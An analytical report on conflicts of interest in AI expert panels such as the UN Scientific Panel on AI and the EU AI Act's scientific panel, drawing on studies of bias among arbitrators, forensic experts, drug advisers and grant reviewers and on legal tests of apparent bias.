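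Anyone could apply for a seat on the UN panel in the autumn of 2025, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, the Inquirer reported. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40 of them, with "due consideration" to governments' nominations. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against the appointments and complained about "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel.

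Developers had no formal part in this process, so they did not nominate the members who work for them. However, most employees would need their employer's consent to take on this much outside work.

Four of the 40 members of the UN's AI panel have their main job at a large American technology company, Tony Oweke pointed out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before joining the Council on Foreign Relations. The UN lists the four members as Joëlle Barral, who leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind; Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya; Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta; and Silvio Savarese, Salesforce's chief scientist. The panel also includes Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that builds its own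 language models.

Other members have ties that are harder to judge. Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing and is its chief scientific officer. Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business but now directs a research laboratory. The published biographies are only a few lines long, so readers can't tell whether Wang still owns Alibaba shares.

The UN resolution requires candidates for the panel to give "full disclosure of all conflicts of interest", including "financial, professional and personal interests that may affect impartiality or independence", and to keep their disclosures up to date once appointed. It does not require the UN to publish these disclosures, although it asks for donations to the panel to be public. It also does not require members with a conflict to step back from a discussion. Employees of the UN system cannot be members, but the resolution does not bar employees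 of AI developers such as Google.

According to Oweke's account of the negotiations, governments broadly agreed that the AI panel needed protection from big technology companies, but they could not agree on detailed operating principles, so they left the panel to write its own procedures. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), an assembly of all member states adopts the conflict-of-interest policy. The AI panel has no such assembly, partly because richer countries wanted to keep governments at a distance. Its scientists therefore have more freedom from governments, but its elected leaders have to write and apply rules for their own colleagues.

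### What service in a personal capacity changes

All 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Guterres said this makes them independent of any government, company or institution, according to the Slovak news agency SITA. That description overstates the independence of a member who is paid by Microsoft.

The main effect of serving in a personal capacity is that a member speaks for herself rather than her employer. A company cannot send an employee to the UN panel to defend its official position or replace her with a colleague, and her support for a finding doesn't commit the company to it. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) explains that members are "experts on mission", a UN status under which each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. A member would therefore have to ignore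 a manager who told her to soften a paragraph. A 1946 convention on the UN's privileges also gives experts on mission immunity from lawsuits over what they say and write in that role.

A panel member who works for an AI developer but serves in a personal capacity keeps the same salary, shares, promotion prospects and confidentiality agreement with the company. A promise to refuse instructions helps only if her employer gives them, and a senior employee can usually work out which sentence would embarrass the company. She might argue for milder wording and sincerely believe that it is more accurate. She could also be entirely independent, since scientists often disagree with their employers. But an informed outsider would still have reason to doubt her independence, and serving in a personal capacity does little to remove that doubt.

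The executive summary of the panel's first report credits AlphaFold with predicting the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Google DeepMind, where Barral works, built AlphaFold. The achievement is real, and the panel would probably have chosen the same example without her. But the resolution does not require a member from DeepMind to leave such a passage to others, or to tell readers whether she worked on it.

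Ties to governments raise the same problem. Before the appointments, Ukraine expressed concern about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Neznamov, the only Russian on the panel, works for Sberbank, an AI developer in which the Russian state owns a majority stake.

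### Interests, donors and evidence at the UN panel

The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the panel had published no declarations of individual members' interests. The panel named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions. The researchers stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture. Dignum disclosed that she had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

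Tucker and colleagues compare the UN panel with other scientific bodies and show that the UN had several options. The European Medicines Agency lets anyone search its experts' declarations. The World Health Organization discloses its experts' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The IPCC's approach would protect members' privacy, and it would be a reasonable minimum if the public knew who sat on the committee and what it could do. Tucker and colleagues prefer full publication because the panel itself warns about power concentrating in a few companies. They also want a conflict-of-interest committee with recusal rules, which would fill the main gap in the resolution.

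The Umeå researchers also objected that the panel relies on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers and groups close to them, even though it notes that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. One of the researchers' examples is an estimate of how quickly the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling. That example seems fairly weak, since the best-known estimates of this kind come from METR, which AI companies don't pay.

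The blogger flyingpenguin wrote in *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* that the UN panel's passage on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model relies on three sources. Two are Anthropic pages, and the third is a post from Mozilla, which participates in a programme Anthropic announced with the model. If he is right, the panel presented a company's account of its own product as a scientific assessment, corroborated only by one of the company's partners.

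This problem is hard to avoid entirely, because the panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research. It can't test a model itself, and sometimes only the developer has published anything about it. The panel could still label claims that rest only on the developer's publications and say how much weight it gave them. A ban on company employees would not have helped, because no member's biography lists a job at Anthropic.

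One of the panel's donors, the Omidyar Network Fund, also has a link to Anthropic. It belongs to the same philanthropic group as the Omidyar Network, which announced in 2024 that it had bought Anthropic shares, according to a Guardian disclosure reported by the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation in criticising the newspaper's funding. The shares are a financial interest in Anthropic on the donor's side, but they don't show that the donor tried to influence the panel.

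In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in the Byline Times article *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, which is not an admission of bias. It matters more whether members disclosed these ties before they drafted the report, and whether the panel acted on them. The UN presents disclosure as its way of keeping the panel impartial, so a conflict revealed only by a journalist would count against that approach.

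The panel still has time to adopt stricter rules before its first comprehensive report, which is due in 2027.

### The EU's independence rule

Article 68 of the EU's AI Act requires every candidate for the scientific panel to show independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models. The European Commission (2025) repeated this requirement in the regulation that sets up the panel and added that experts should act "independently, impartially and objectively".

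The rule covers far more than the frontier developers. In the AI Act, a provider is roughly anyone who develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into use under their own name, even for free. The rule would exclude Barral, Tadesse, Nickel and Savarese, and almost certainly Neznamov and Orús. It might also exclude professors with a start-up, such as Vukosi Marivate, a UN panel member and professor in Pretoria who co-founded Lelapa AI.

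However, the AI Act doesn't define independence, so it's debatable whether researchers are independent if they have less direct ties, such as a grant from Google or a past fee for testing a model for OpenAI. Kai Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, wrote in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that the best AI researchers often have such contacts with industry. He saw no problem with this if the panel also had a decent number of experts without ties and was impartial as a group.

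Article 68 sets its conditions for each expert, so an independent majority can't make up for one member who fails them, even though a mixed group probably catches some of its members' biases. Zenner's view is more useful for judging weak or old ties, where the Commission has some discretion, than for justifying the appointment of a developer's employee.

The AI Act also requires members to draw up publicly available declarations of interests, so outsiders can compare a member's declaration with the panel's advice and object if something looks wrong. Members may not seek or take instructions from anyone, and the AI Office must have procedures to prevent and manage conflicts of interest. These rules are much closer to what the Umeå researchers want than anything in the UN resolution.

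Governments influence the EU panel through quotas. According to Zenner, member states pressed the Commission to reserve 80% of the seats (48 of 60) for experts from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland, leaving 12 for the rest of the world. Each member state should also have at least one expert, if a candidate meets the criteria and the panel still covers the necessary subjects. Zenner doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply a specialist in the most advanced models. Since American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, the quotas may well exclude as much expertise as the independence rule does.

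The Commission chose the members from hundreds of applicants. One member works at the Center for AI Safety, which is not an AI provider in the ordinary sense.

The panel has less control over its procedures than its UN counterpart. Under the European Commission's *Article 8 Rules of procedure* (2025), its members adopt their rules by simple majority, but only "on a proposal by and in agreement with the Secretariat". The Secretariat, the officials who support the panel, can therefore block a rule that members want, including a stricter one on recusal.

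### How a qualified alert works

Most of the EU panel's work is technical advice. In its call for applicants, the European Commission (2025) listed tasks such as developing benchmarks and advising on which models carry systemic risk. The panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" on its own initiative under Article 90 of the AI Act.

The EU AI Act's scientific panel may issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Suppose a developer trained a model with slightly less computation than the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but the model was as capable as models above it. The panel could set out the facts and its reasons in an alert, and the Commission could then classify the model as one with systemic risk, which would give its developer extra duties.

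An alert allows the Commission to use its investigative powers but doesn't oblige it to. The AI Office has to inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, before the Commission acts.

The EU has a stronger reason than the UN to exclude company employees because its panel can send alerts about particular models. An OpenAI employee on the panel might resist an alert about an OpenAI model, or be too eager to send one about a Google model. She might also see confidential material about a competitor. Even if she acted properly, a developer under investigation could argue that a rival's employee had helped to start the investigation.

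### The International AI Safety Report

Countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report to give governments a common account of the evidence. It does not issue alerts or conduct investigations. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and 96 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, according to the Wikipedia entry *International AI Safety Report*.

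Each participating government nominates one representative to an expert advisory panel, which also includes representatives of the EU, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the UN. The panel advises on the content, but Bengio and a group of independent experts write the report and have the final say. A government can therefore raise concerns with the writers, but it can't strike out a sentence as it could in an IPCC summary.

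Company staff have a more limited role than they do at the UN. As reviewers, they can point out technical mistakes or research the writers missed, but the writers decide what to change. A self-serving comment therefore affects the published text only if it persuades someone who doesn't work for the reviewer's company. Reviewers can still be influential, especially on subjects that few outsiders understand.

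The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) summarises its procedures under four aims: openness of process, transparency, diverse expertise and evidence-based evaluation. Avoiding conflicts of interest is not among them. The procedures allow writers to record dissenting views when they can't reach consensus. This also helps with conflicts of interest, because readers could notice if the experts with company ties were the ones who objected to a finding. The UN panel, in contrast, described its preliminary report as a "broad consensus" that no member had to endorse in every detail.

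The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (interim version, 2024) names a secretariat at the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. The institute also tests companies' models and needs their cooperation to do so, so it has its own reason to stay on good terms with developers. This tie is fairly remote, because the secretariat supports the writers and doesn't decide what they conclude.

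Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so if the two reports agree that a risk is serious, their agreement counts as somewhat less than two separate opinions. In a related point, the Umeå researchers wrote that the UN report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research of some of the panel's most prominent members. They did not doubt those members' integrity.

### Does excluding company staff cost competence?

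The best argument for admitting company employees is that they know things other people don't. The UN panel wrote that evaluation expertise is concentrated where AI is built. Without it, a panel might accept an inflated benchmark score or propose a test that any competent engineer could defeat.

Some of what AI developers' employees know is skill, such as a sense of how training goes wrong or which results are too good to be true, and they can use it quite freely on a panel. But outsiders most lack information about unreleased models, internal tests and incidents, which confidentiality agreements usually stop employees from sharing. Those agreements still apply when employees serve in a personal capacity. METR didn't need an Anthropic employee on its team to learn about Anthropic's internal data, because Anthropic agreed to show it.

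The UN panel's membership also supports the argument only modestly. Nickel's work on the alignment and governance of frontier AI is close to the panel's hardest questions. Tadesse's laboratory and Barral's work on healthcare are useful for a report that also covers AI's benefits, but they are less relevant to whether a frontier model is safe. None of the biographies lists a job at OpenAI. The panel therefore accepts doubts about its independence without gaining much first-hand knowledge of how some leading developers test their models. However, short biographies can understate what people know, and these members may contribute a good deal that outsiders don't see.

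The EU panel probably needs hands-on skill more, because it helps to design evaluations and classify models. It can recruit academics, staff of independent evaluators and former company employees, but the quotas shrink an already small pool of candidates. The independence rule therefore likely makes this panel somewhat less competent. That tradeoff seems justified, because the panel can prompt an investigation of one company that benefits another.

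Panels can draw on some of AI developers' expertise without giving their employees a seat. In a proposal for the UN panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommended a separate advisory council of large and small AI companies to report on new risks and trends. It also recommended allowing up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. The limit would keep them from dominating a large group, though three could easily lead a group of six.

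Reviewers and advisers cannot fully replace members, because a reviewer who sees only a finished draft may realise too late that the panel asked the wrong question. Panels could reduce this problem by consulting company staff while planning their work, and the UN resolution already allows its panel to consult outside experts informally.

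## Do ties to an interested party change what experts conclude?

Rules that keep developers' employees off a panel are based on the assumption that ties to an interested party change experts' judgment. Studies of arbitrators, courtroom experts, drug advisers and grant reviewers mostly support this. The size of the effect varies a lot, however, and experts with ties sometimes know more. There is very little research on whether ties also change the judgment of people who evaluate AI models.

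Past decisions alone can't show whether ties to a party change what experts conclude. If arbitrators usually side with the party that appointed them, the appointment may have influenced them, or the party may have picked people who already agreed with it. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by assigning experts to a side at random.

### Arbitrators and courtroom experts

An arbitrator is a private judge who settles a dispute in place of a court, and each party usually appoints one. Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, gave professional arbitrators a short description of an invented dispute. They told some that one of the parties had appointed them. The others had a "blind" appointment, meaning they didn't know who had chosen them. All the arbitrators then said how the parties should divide the costs of the arbitration.

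In an experiment with 266 participants, arbitrators who knew which party had appointed them were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to shift costs to the other party, according to Puig's summary, *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators* (Wolters Kluwer). This is a large effect for such a weak tie, since the party was invented and could not pay anyone or hire them again. However, arbitrators have a lot of discretion over costs, and they may be less flexible about who should win. Puig also acknowledges that the experiment can't show how one arbitrator's bias affects a whole tribunal's decision.

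In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie and colleagues (2013) deceived the participants to make their experiment more realistic. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two tests of how dangerous an offender is, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) and the Static-99. In return, the experts agreed to score case files at $100 each, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. When 108 of them returned three weeks later, a lawyer told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. He talked to them for 15 minutes and left, and then they all scored the same offenders.

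On the PCL-R, the prosecution's experts scored the three main offenders about three points higher on average than the defence's experts did. The largest difference in the study was 0.85 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider a large effect. When Murrie and colleagues paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary disagreement should produce such a gap less than 3% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the effect was much smaller on the Static-99, which leaves less to the expert's judgment.

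Not every expert showed bias, Murrie said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. The experts' experience and specialty did not predict who would. When the researchers later sent participants their scores, most participants thought that other people were more vulnerable to bias. Public-sector experts suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. An evaluator's sincere belief in her own independence is therefore weak evidence that she is independent.

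Ties seem to matter less when the evidence is clear. Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter asked 100 specialists in the reliability of child witnesses to review a police interview from a simulated abuse case, and assigned them at random to the prosecution or the defence. Despite its title, Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* reports that the experts' planned testimony favoured their own side when the interview was fairly sound, but not when the police had asked badly leading questions. The experts' side influenced what they planned to talk about more than how they rated the evidence, and had no significant effect on their ratings of the child's accuracy or the quality of the interview.

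Experts can also present the same score in different ways. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a study of 109 evaluators that linked the side they worked for to how they reported and interpreted scores. For example, an evaluator can make an offender with the same score look more dangerous by quoting reoffending rates over ten years or rates from a high-risk comparison group. The evaluators were not randomly assigned to a side, so some may have had these habits before they were hired.

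### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new medicines, though the agency makes the final decision. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. It separated members with ties only to the sponsor (the company whose drug was under review) from members who also had ties to its competitors.

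She reported odds ratios, which divide the odds that a member with a given tie votes for the sponsor by the odds for a member without ties. The last column below converts them into probabilities, assuming that a member without ties would vote for the sponsor 60% of the time. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the tie had no effect.

| Member's ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Chance of a vote for the sponsor |
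|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | 60% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 69% |
| Advisory board of the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 88% |

Pham-Kanter concluded that FDA advisory committee members with ties only to the sponsor tended to favour it, while members with ties to several companies did not. This seems plausible, because someone who advises three rival companies has little reason to help one of them at the others' expense. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2016) reports that members who had received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to vote for the sponsor than members without ties.

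However, the difference between 1.49 and 1.16 is modest and could be partly due to chance. The result for advisory boards looks large but probably rests on few people, since The Milbank Quarterly does not list these boards among the most common conflicts. The ties were also not randomly assigned. A company presumably invites doctors onto its advisory board because they like its approach, so they might have voted for its drug without any payment.

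Biased votes also don't necessarily change the result. According to the Pink Sheet, a trade publication, the consumer group Public Citizen studied 221 committee meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found only a "weak relationship" between some conflicts and votes. It also found that excluding the conflicted members would not have changed the outcomes. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reported another analysis that reached a similar conclusion. In Pham-Kanter's data, only about 13% of the people at a typical meeting had a conflict, so the others could usually outvote them. When a developer relies on a single evaluation team, there are no other evaluators to outvote that team if it is biased.

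### Bias and expertise among grant reviewers

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses committees of scientists to decide which medical research to fund. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) studied whether these scientists favour research close to their own and whether they judge it more accurately. An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), explains the method in detail, though some of its figures may differ from the published ones.

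Li linked almost 100,000 grant applications to the committees that reviewed them. She treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. She measured an application's quality by counting later citations to the research it proposed. She could do this even for rejected applications, because applicants had often nearly finished the research when they applied and published it without the grant.

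Good scientists get more citations, so an applicant cited by many reviewers might simply deserve the grant. Li therefore compared applicants cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent committee members. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones but similar scientific qualifications.

In the draft, each additional close permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, the same effect as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. But close reviewers were better at recognising the best work in their area. The correlation Li used to measure this was over 50% higher when at least one permanent member was close. If the NIH excluded close reviewers, the average quality of funded projects would fall by around 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science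 gets funded?* (2017). The benefits of expertise only "weakly dominate" the harm from bias, according to the published abstract.

Li's draft includes a simple model of this tradeoff. Let Q be the quality of a project and U the value of spending the money on something else. An unbiased reviewer recommends the project if she expects Q to exceed U. A close reviewer can estimate Q more precisely, but also gets a personal benefit B if the committee funds her area. She recommends the project if she expects Q to exceed U − B, so she supports some projects that aren't worth the money. If B is small, the committee still does best to follow her advice. Above a certain level of B, the committee learns nothing useful from her recommendation and rejects every project in her area.

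The same reasoning applies to the argument that AI panels need industry experts. Their expertise is valuable only if their bias is small enough, and we can't tell from Li's results whether it is. Her reviewers had cited the applicants but did not work for them. An engineer who owns shares in the developer she evaluates might be much more biased than they were.

Closeness to the work under review doesn't always make reviewers more lenient. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* (2016) cites a blinded experiment in which reviewers whose own work was closer to an application judged it more harshly. They may have noticed more flaws or seen the applicant as a competitor.

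### Why experts with ties might judge differently

Experts with ties to a developer might judge more favourably for at least four reasons. The developer might choose experts who already agree with it (selection). An expert might start to identify with the developer after it appoints her (loyalty), or hope that it will hire her again (future work). She might also share the developer's assumptions because she trained with its staff and reads the same research (shared beliefs). This table shows which of these reasons could explain each study's results.

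| Study | Selection | Loyalty | Future work | Shared beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puig and Strezhnev | No, random assignment | Yes | Unlikely, the dispute was invented | No, random assignment |
| Murrie and colleagues | No, random assignment | Yes | Possible, the experts thought the job was real | Only if the lawyer's talk changed their beliefs |
| Pham-Kanter | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
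| Li | Unlikely to explain much, given her comparisons | Possible, but nobody represented a party | Not tested | Probably the main reason |

Both experiments are good evidence that appointment alone can influence experts. They probably understate the total effect of letting a party choose, because they deliberately removed selection. AAFS (2014), a conference abstract from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, reports the same pattern in real court cases, where lawyers can look for an expert who already agrees with them.

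Experts also choose whom they work for. McAuliff and Arter's participants were more willing to testify for the prosecution when the interview was sound, and for the defence when it was not. Similarly, researchers who think nobody should build frontier models may be unwilling to work inside a developer. The remaining candidates would then be more sympathetic to developers on average, even if the developer didn't screen for opinions.

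None of the four studies isolates the effect of hoping for future work. Researchers could test it by telling half the experts that the party can never hire them again, then checking whether those experts are less biased than the rest.

### Industry ties in AI research and evaluation

There seems to be no published controlled study of whether ties change what evaluators of frontier models conclude. The closest comparison is in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, in which Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from third parties. They used a scale from 0 to 3 to score how much detail each gave on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

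The gap is very large, but part of it probably comes from the method. A developer's report scored zero on every topic it didn't cover, while the researchers found many of the third-party papers by searching for work on the same topics. They also scored only how much detail a report contained, so a detailed report with a wrong conclusion could get the top score. They left out joint evaluations by METR, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute because these cover other risks, such as biological weapons. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the evaluators most relevant to frontier safety.

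For the same study, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything" about the environment. Another said that their company downplayed its work on bias because of the political climate. Meta reported its tests for bias in detail for several early models, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent one. Companies can do all of this without falsifying a result. Reuel and colleagues disclosed that some of them had contributed to models or evaluations in the study.

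Other researchers have counted industry ties in AI research without testing their effects. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced large language models. At least one author had an industry affiliation in 27.65% of the papers, and in more than a third of the papers from 2024. The field's main association did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest at its conferences.

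*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), a study of about 49,800 conference papers from 1998 to 2022, found that industry-funded research increasingly cites other industry-funded research. This could be a sign of shared beliefs, since researchers who mostly read each other may stop questioning their common assumptions. But companies also did much of the work that later researchers needed to cite, which could explain the trend too.

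People arguing about AI policy can also fail to disclose their industry ties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) claims that five of the seventeen people who wrote an article on evidence-based AI policy had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. Readers should have known about these ties, but their existence doesn't show that they changed the article, which had twelve other authors.

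A proper test would give evaluators identical evidence about a model and tell them, at random, that either the developer or a public body had appointed them. Researchers could then compare how serious the evaluators thought the problems were, which further tests they asked for, when they stopped looking and what they put in the summary. Training the model to have a hidden flaw would help, because researchers could then measure who missed it as well as who disagreed.

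Such an experiment would be difficult but probably feasible. By the standard sample-size formula, researchers would need about 45 evaluators for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the largest Murrie and colleagues found. For an effect half that size, they would need about 175, which is a lot in a field of a few dozen organisations.

Researchers could also study existing evaluations. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing authors' work before and after they join a company, and the same method could work for evaluators who negotiate for a job at a developer. Another option is to compare the conclusions of published evaluations by who paid for them. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a similar analysis in nutrition, where studies funded entirely by industry were seven times more likely to reach favourable conclusions than studies without industry funding. In AI, such a comparison would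 have to account for evaluators testing different models for different risks.

### How far the older findings apply to AI

The basic finding of the two experiments probably applies to AI evaluators. Forensic experts had professional training, well-researched tests and an ethical duty to be impartial, yet a 15-minute talk still influenced many of them. Evaluators of frontier models have less standardised tests and must often interpret ambiguous behaviour, which leaves more room for bias. Evaluators on different sides are less likely to disagree about something blatant, such as a model that has broken into another company's systems.

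AI evaluation also lacks a safeguard that courts have. In court, the defence can hire its own expert to answer the prosecution's, and the judge or jury hears both. Nobody routinely appoints a second team to argue that a developer's model is more dangerous than the first team said.

AI evaluators also have few potential clients, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. An arbitrator who annoys one company, by contrast, can work for thousands of others. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) argue in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many evaluation organisations are small and therefore vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they assess. They argue mainly by analogy with financial auditing and have no data on AI evaluators, but the incentive they describe is real.

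Pham-Kanter's results suggest that ties to several developers might be less harmful than a tie to one. METR's free access to three developers' models, for example, gives it less reason to favour any one of them. But this is true only when the developers' interests conflict. If an evaluator has to judge whether frontier models in general need stricter rules, all three companies may prefer the same answer, and ties to all of them would then bias the evaluator more than a tie to one.

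Indirect ties are even harder to judge from the older studies. Pham-Kanter's voting data included members' own reported interests, but not those of organisations they belonged to. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) begins to examine FDA committee members who are active in advocacy groups that drug companies fund. Evaluators at AI nonprofits whose donors own shares in developers are in a somewhat similar position.

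The biggest difference is that a frontier developer controls what its evaluators see, whereas Murrie and colleagues gave every expert the same files and told them which tests to use. An experiment with fixed files can't measure whether a grateful evaluator asks for less access or a cautious developer refuses more requests.

The main bias in AI evaluation may therefore lie in what nobody tests. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) pointed out that government and independent evaluators mostly tested models after the developers had added safeguards, possibly because they had limited access to earlier versions. If a model with safeguards refuses to help with a biological weapon, evaluators learn that the safeguards worked in that test, but not how much the model could help someone who got around them. An evaluator with no ties to the developer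 would not have learned this either.

Some evaluators now have access to internal models, so this description no longer fits all of them. But the problem remains wherever a developer sets the scope of an evaluation, because readers can compare evaluators' conclusions only about tests that were run.

### Does reputation keep evaluators honest?

Evaluators have a strong reason to resist bias, because their work is worth little if nobody believes it. A developer gains hardly any credibility from an evaluator that approves everything. If an evaluator played down a serious problem and someone later discovered it, governments, donors and other developers might stop trusting the evaluator. The few organisations in the field also know each other's work well, so a reputation for leniency could spread quickly.

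The two experiments mostly left out this restraint. The arbitrators answered a survey about an invented dispute, and the forensic experts scored files without having to defend their scores in public. Both groups might have been more careful if critics could have examined their reasoning. But the experiments also left out most of the pressure that a real tie creates, such as the prospect of a much better-paid job.

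Evaluators have published unwelcome findings. METR has criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports and, with Redwood Research, exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. This is strong evidence that ties to developers don't guarantee approval, but weaker evidence that they have no effect. The public can't see which criticisms evaluators softened or dropped, so it can't tell how often concern for reputation failed to keep them candid. An evaluator can also protect its reputation by being tough on a few visible issues while not making requests that would upset the developer. Concern for reputation works best as a safeguard when outsiders can check the evaluator's work, which they often can't do here.

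Reputation has also failed as a safeguard in auditing, a much older profession. Koivula and Tlaie point to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. The firm had a valuable name to protect, but it overlooked signs of fraud rather than risk losing the client. This is only one case, and most auditors don't behave this way. Still, the people who want to keep a client may not be the ones who lose most when the firm's reputation suffers.

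METR's record also says much less about what an evaluator would publish if it depended on a developer for most of its income.

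## Which legal tests of bias could apply to a panel with developer-chosen members?

Experiments can show that appointment influences experts on average, but not that it influenced a particular panel member. Courts have the same problem when a losing party complains that the judge was biased. They mostly ask how the judge's position would look to a sensible outsider who knew the facts, rather than requiring proof of bias. Courts in Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States each put that question somewhat differently. Their tests may not bind a panel that only advises, or one that exists only by contract. The tests are still useful without legal force, because applying them requires people to say which ties should stop someone from judging, and why.

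### Why courts look at appearances

All of the tests come from an old rule that nobody may judge their own case. The US Supreme Court's *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co* (2009) quotes James Madison's explanation that a man's interest "would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity". A developer's chief executive would plainly break this rule by sitting on a panel that judges the developer's model.

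Most ties are weaker than that, and their effect on someone's judgment is hard to discover. In Caperton, the US Supreme Court noted that judges examine their own motives in private and may misread them, so the law can't rely on their conclusions alone. Courts also want the public to be able to trust the result. In the best-known statement of this idea, quoted in Local Government Lawyer, the English judge Lord Hewart said in 1924 that justice should "manifestly and undoubtedly be seen to be done".

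A test of appearances disqualifies some people who would have judged fairly. A court can usually find another judge, but AI evaluation has far fewer experts to choose from, so losing those people does more harm there.

### What an informed observer would think

The main British test comes from *Magill v. Porter* (2001), usually called Porter v Magill, which was decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. An auditor, John Magill, investigated the sale of council homes in London and held the politician Shirley Porter and others responsible for a loss of about £31 million. Before he had finished, he announced his provisional findings at a televised press conference, where a stack of ring binders bearing his firm's name sat on his desk, apparently watched by a security guard. Porter argued that he looked biased.

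A court applying the test first establishes all the circumstances that bear on the complaint. It then asks whether "the fair-minded and informed observer", after considering those facts, "would conclude that there was a real possibility that the tribunal was biased". The House of Lords held that Magill passed this test. It thought the press conference was an exercise in self-promotion, but he had stressed that his findings were provisional, and he later made no finding of misconduct against three people he had provisionally blamed.

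The judges gave no weight to Magill's assurances that he was unbiased. They said Porter's suspicions were a reason to look into the matter but stopped being important once the court looked at it objectively. On an AI panel, likewise, an evaluator's statement that it is independent would not help it much, and a critic's distrust would not be enough to remove the evaluator.

A later ruling, summarised in the New Law Journal's *Judiciary bias* (2008), describes the observer as "neither complacent nor unduly sensitive or suspicious". She is also informed, so she would presumably know how small the field of AI evaluation is and wouldn't be alarmed that an evaluator once wrote a paper with someone at OpenAI. *The Rule Against Bias* (Groves, 2009) calls her a fiction. In practice, judges decide what she would think, which makes borderline cases hard to predict.

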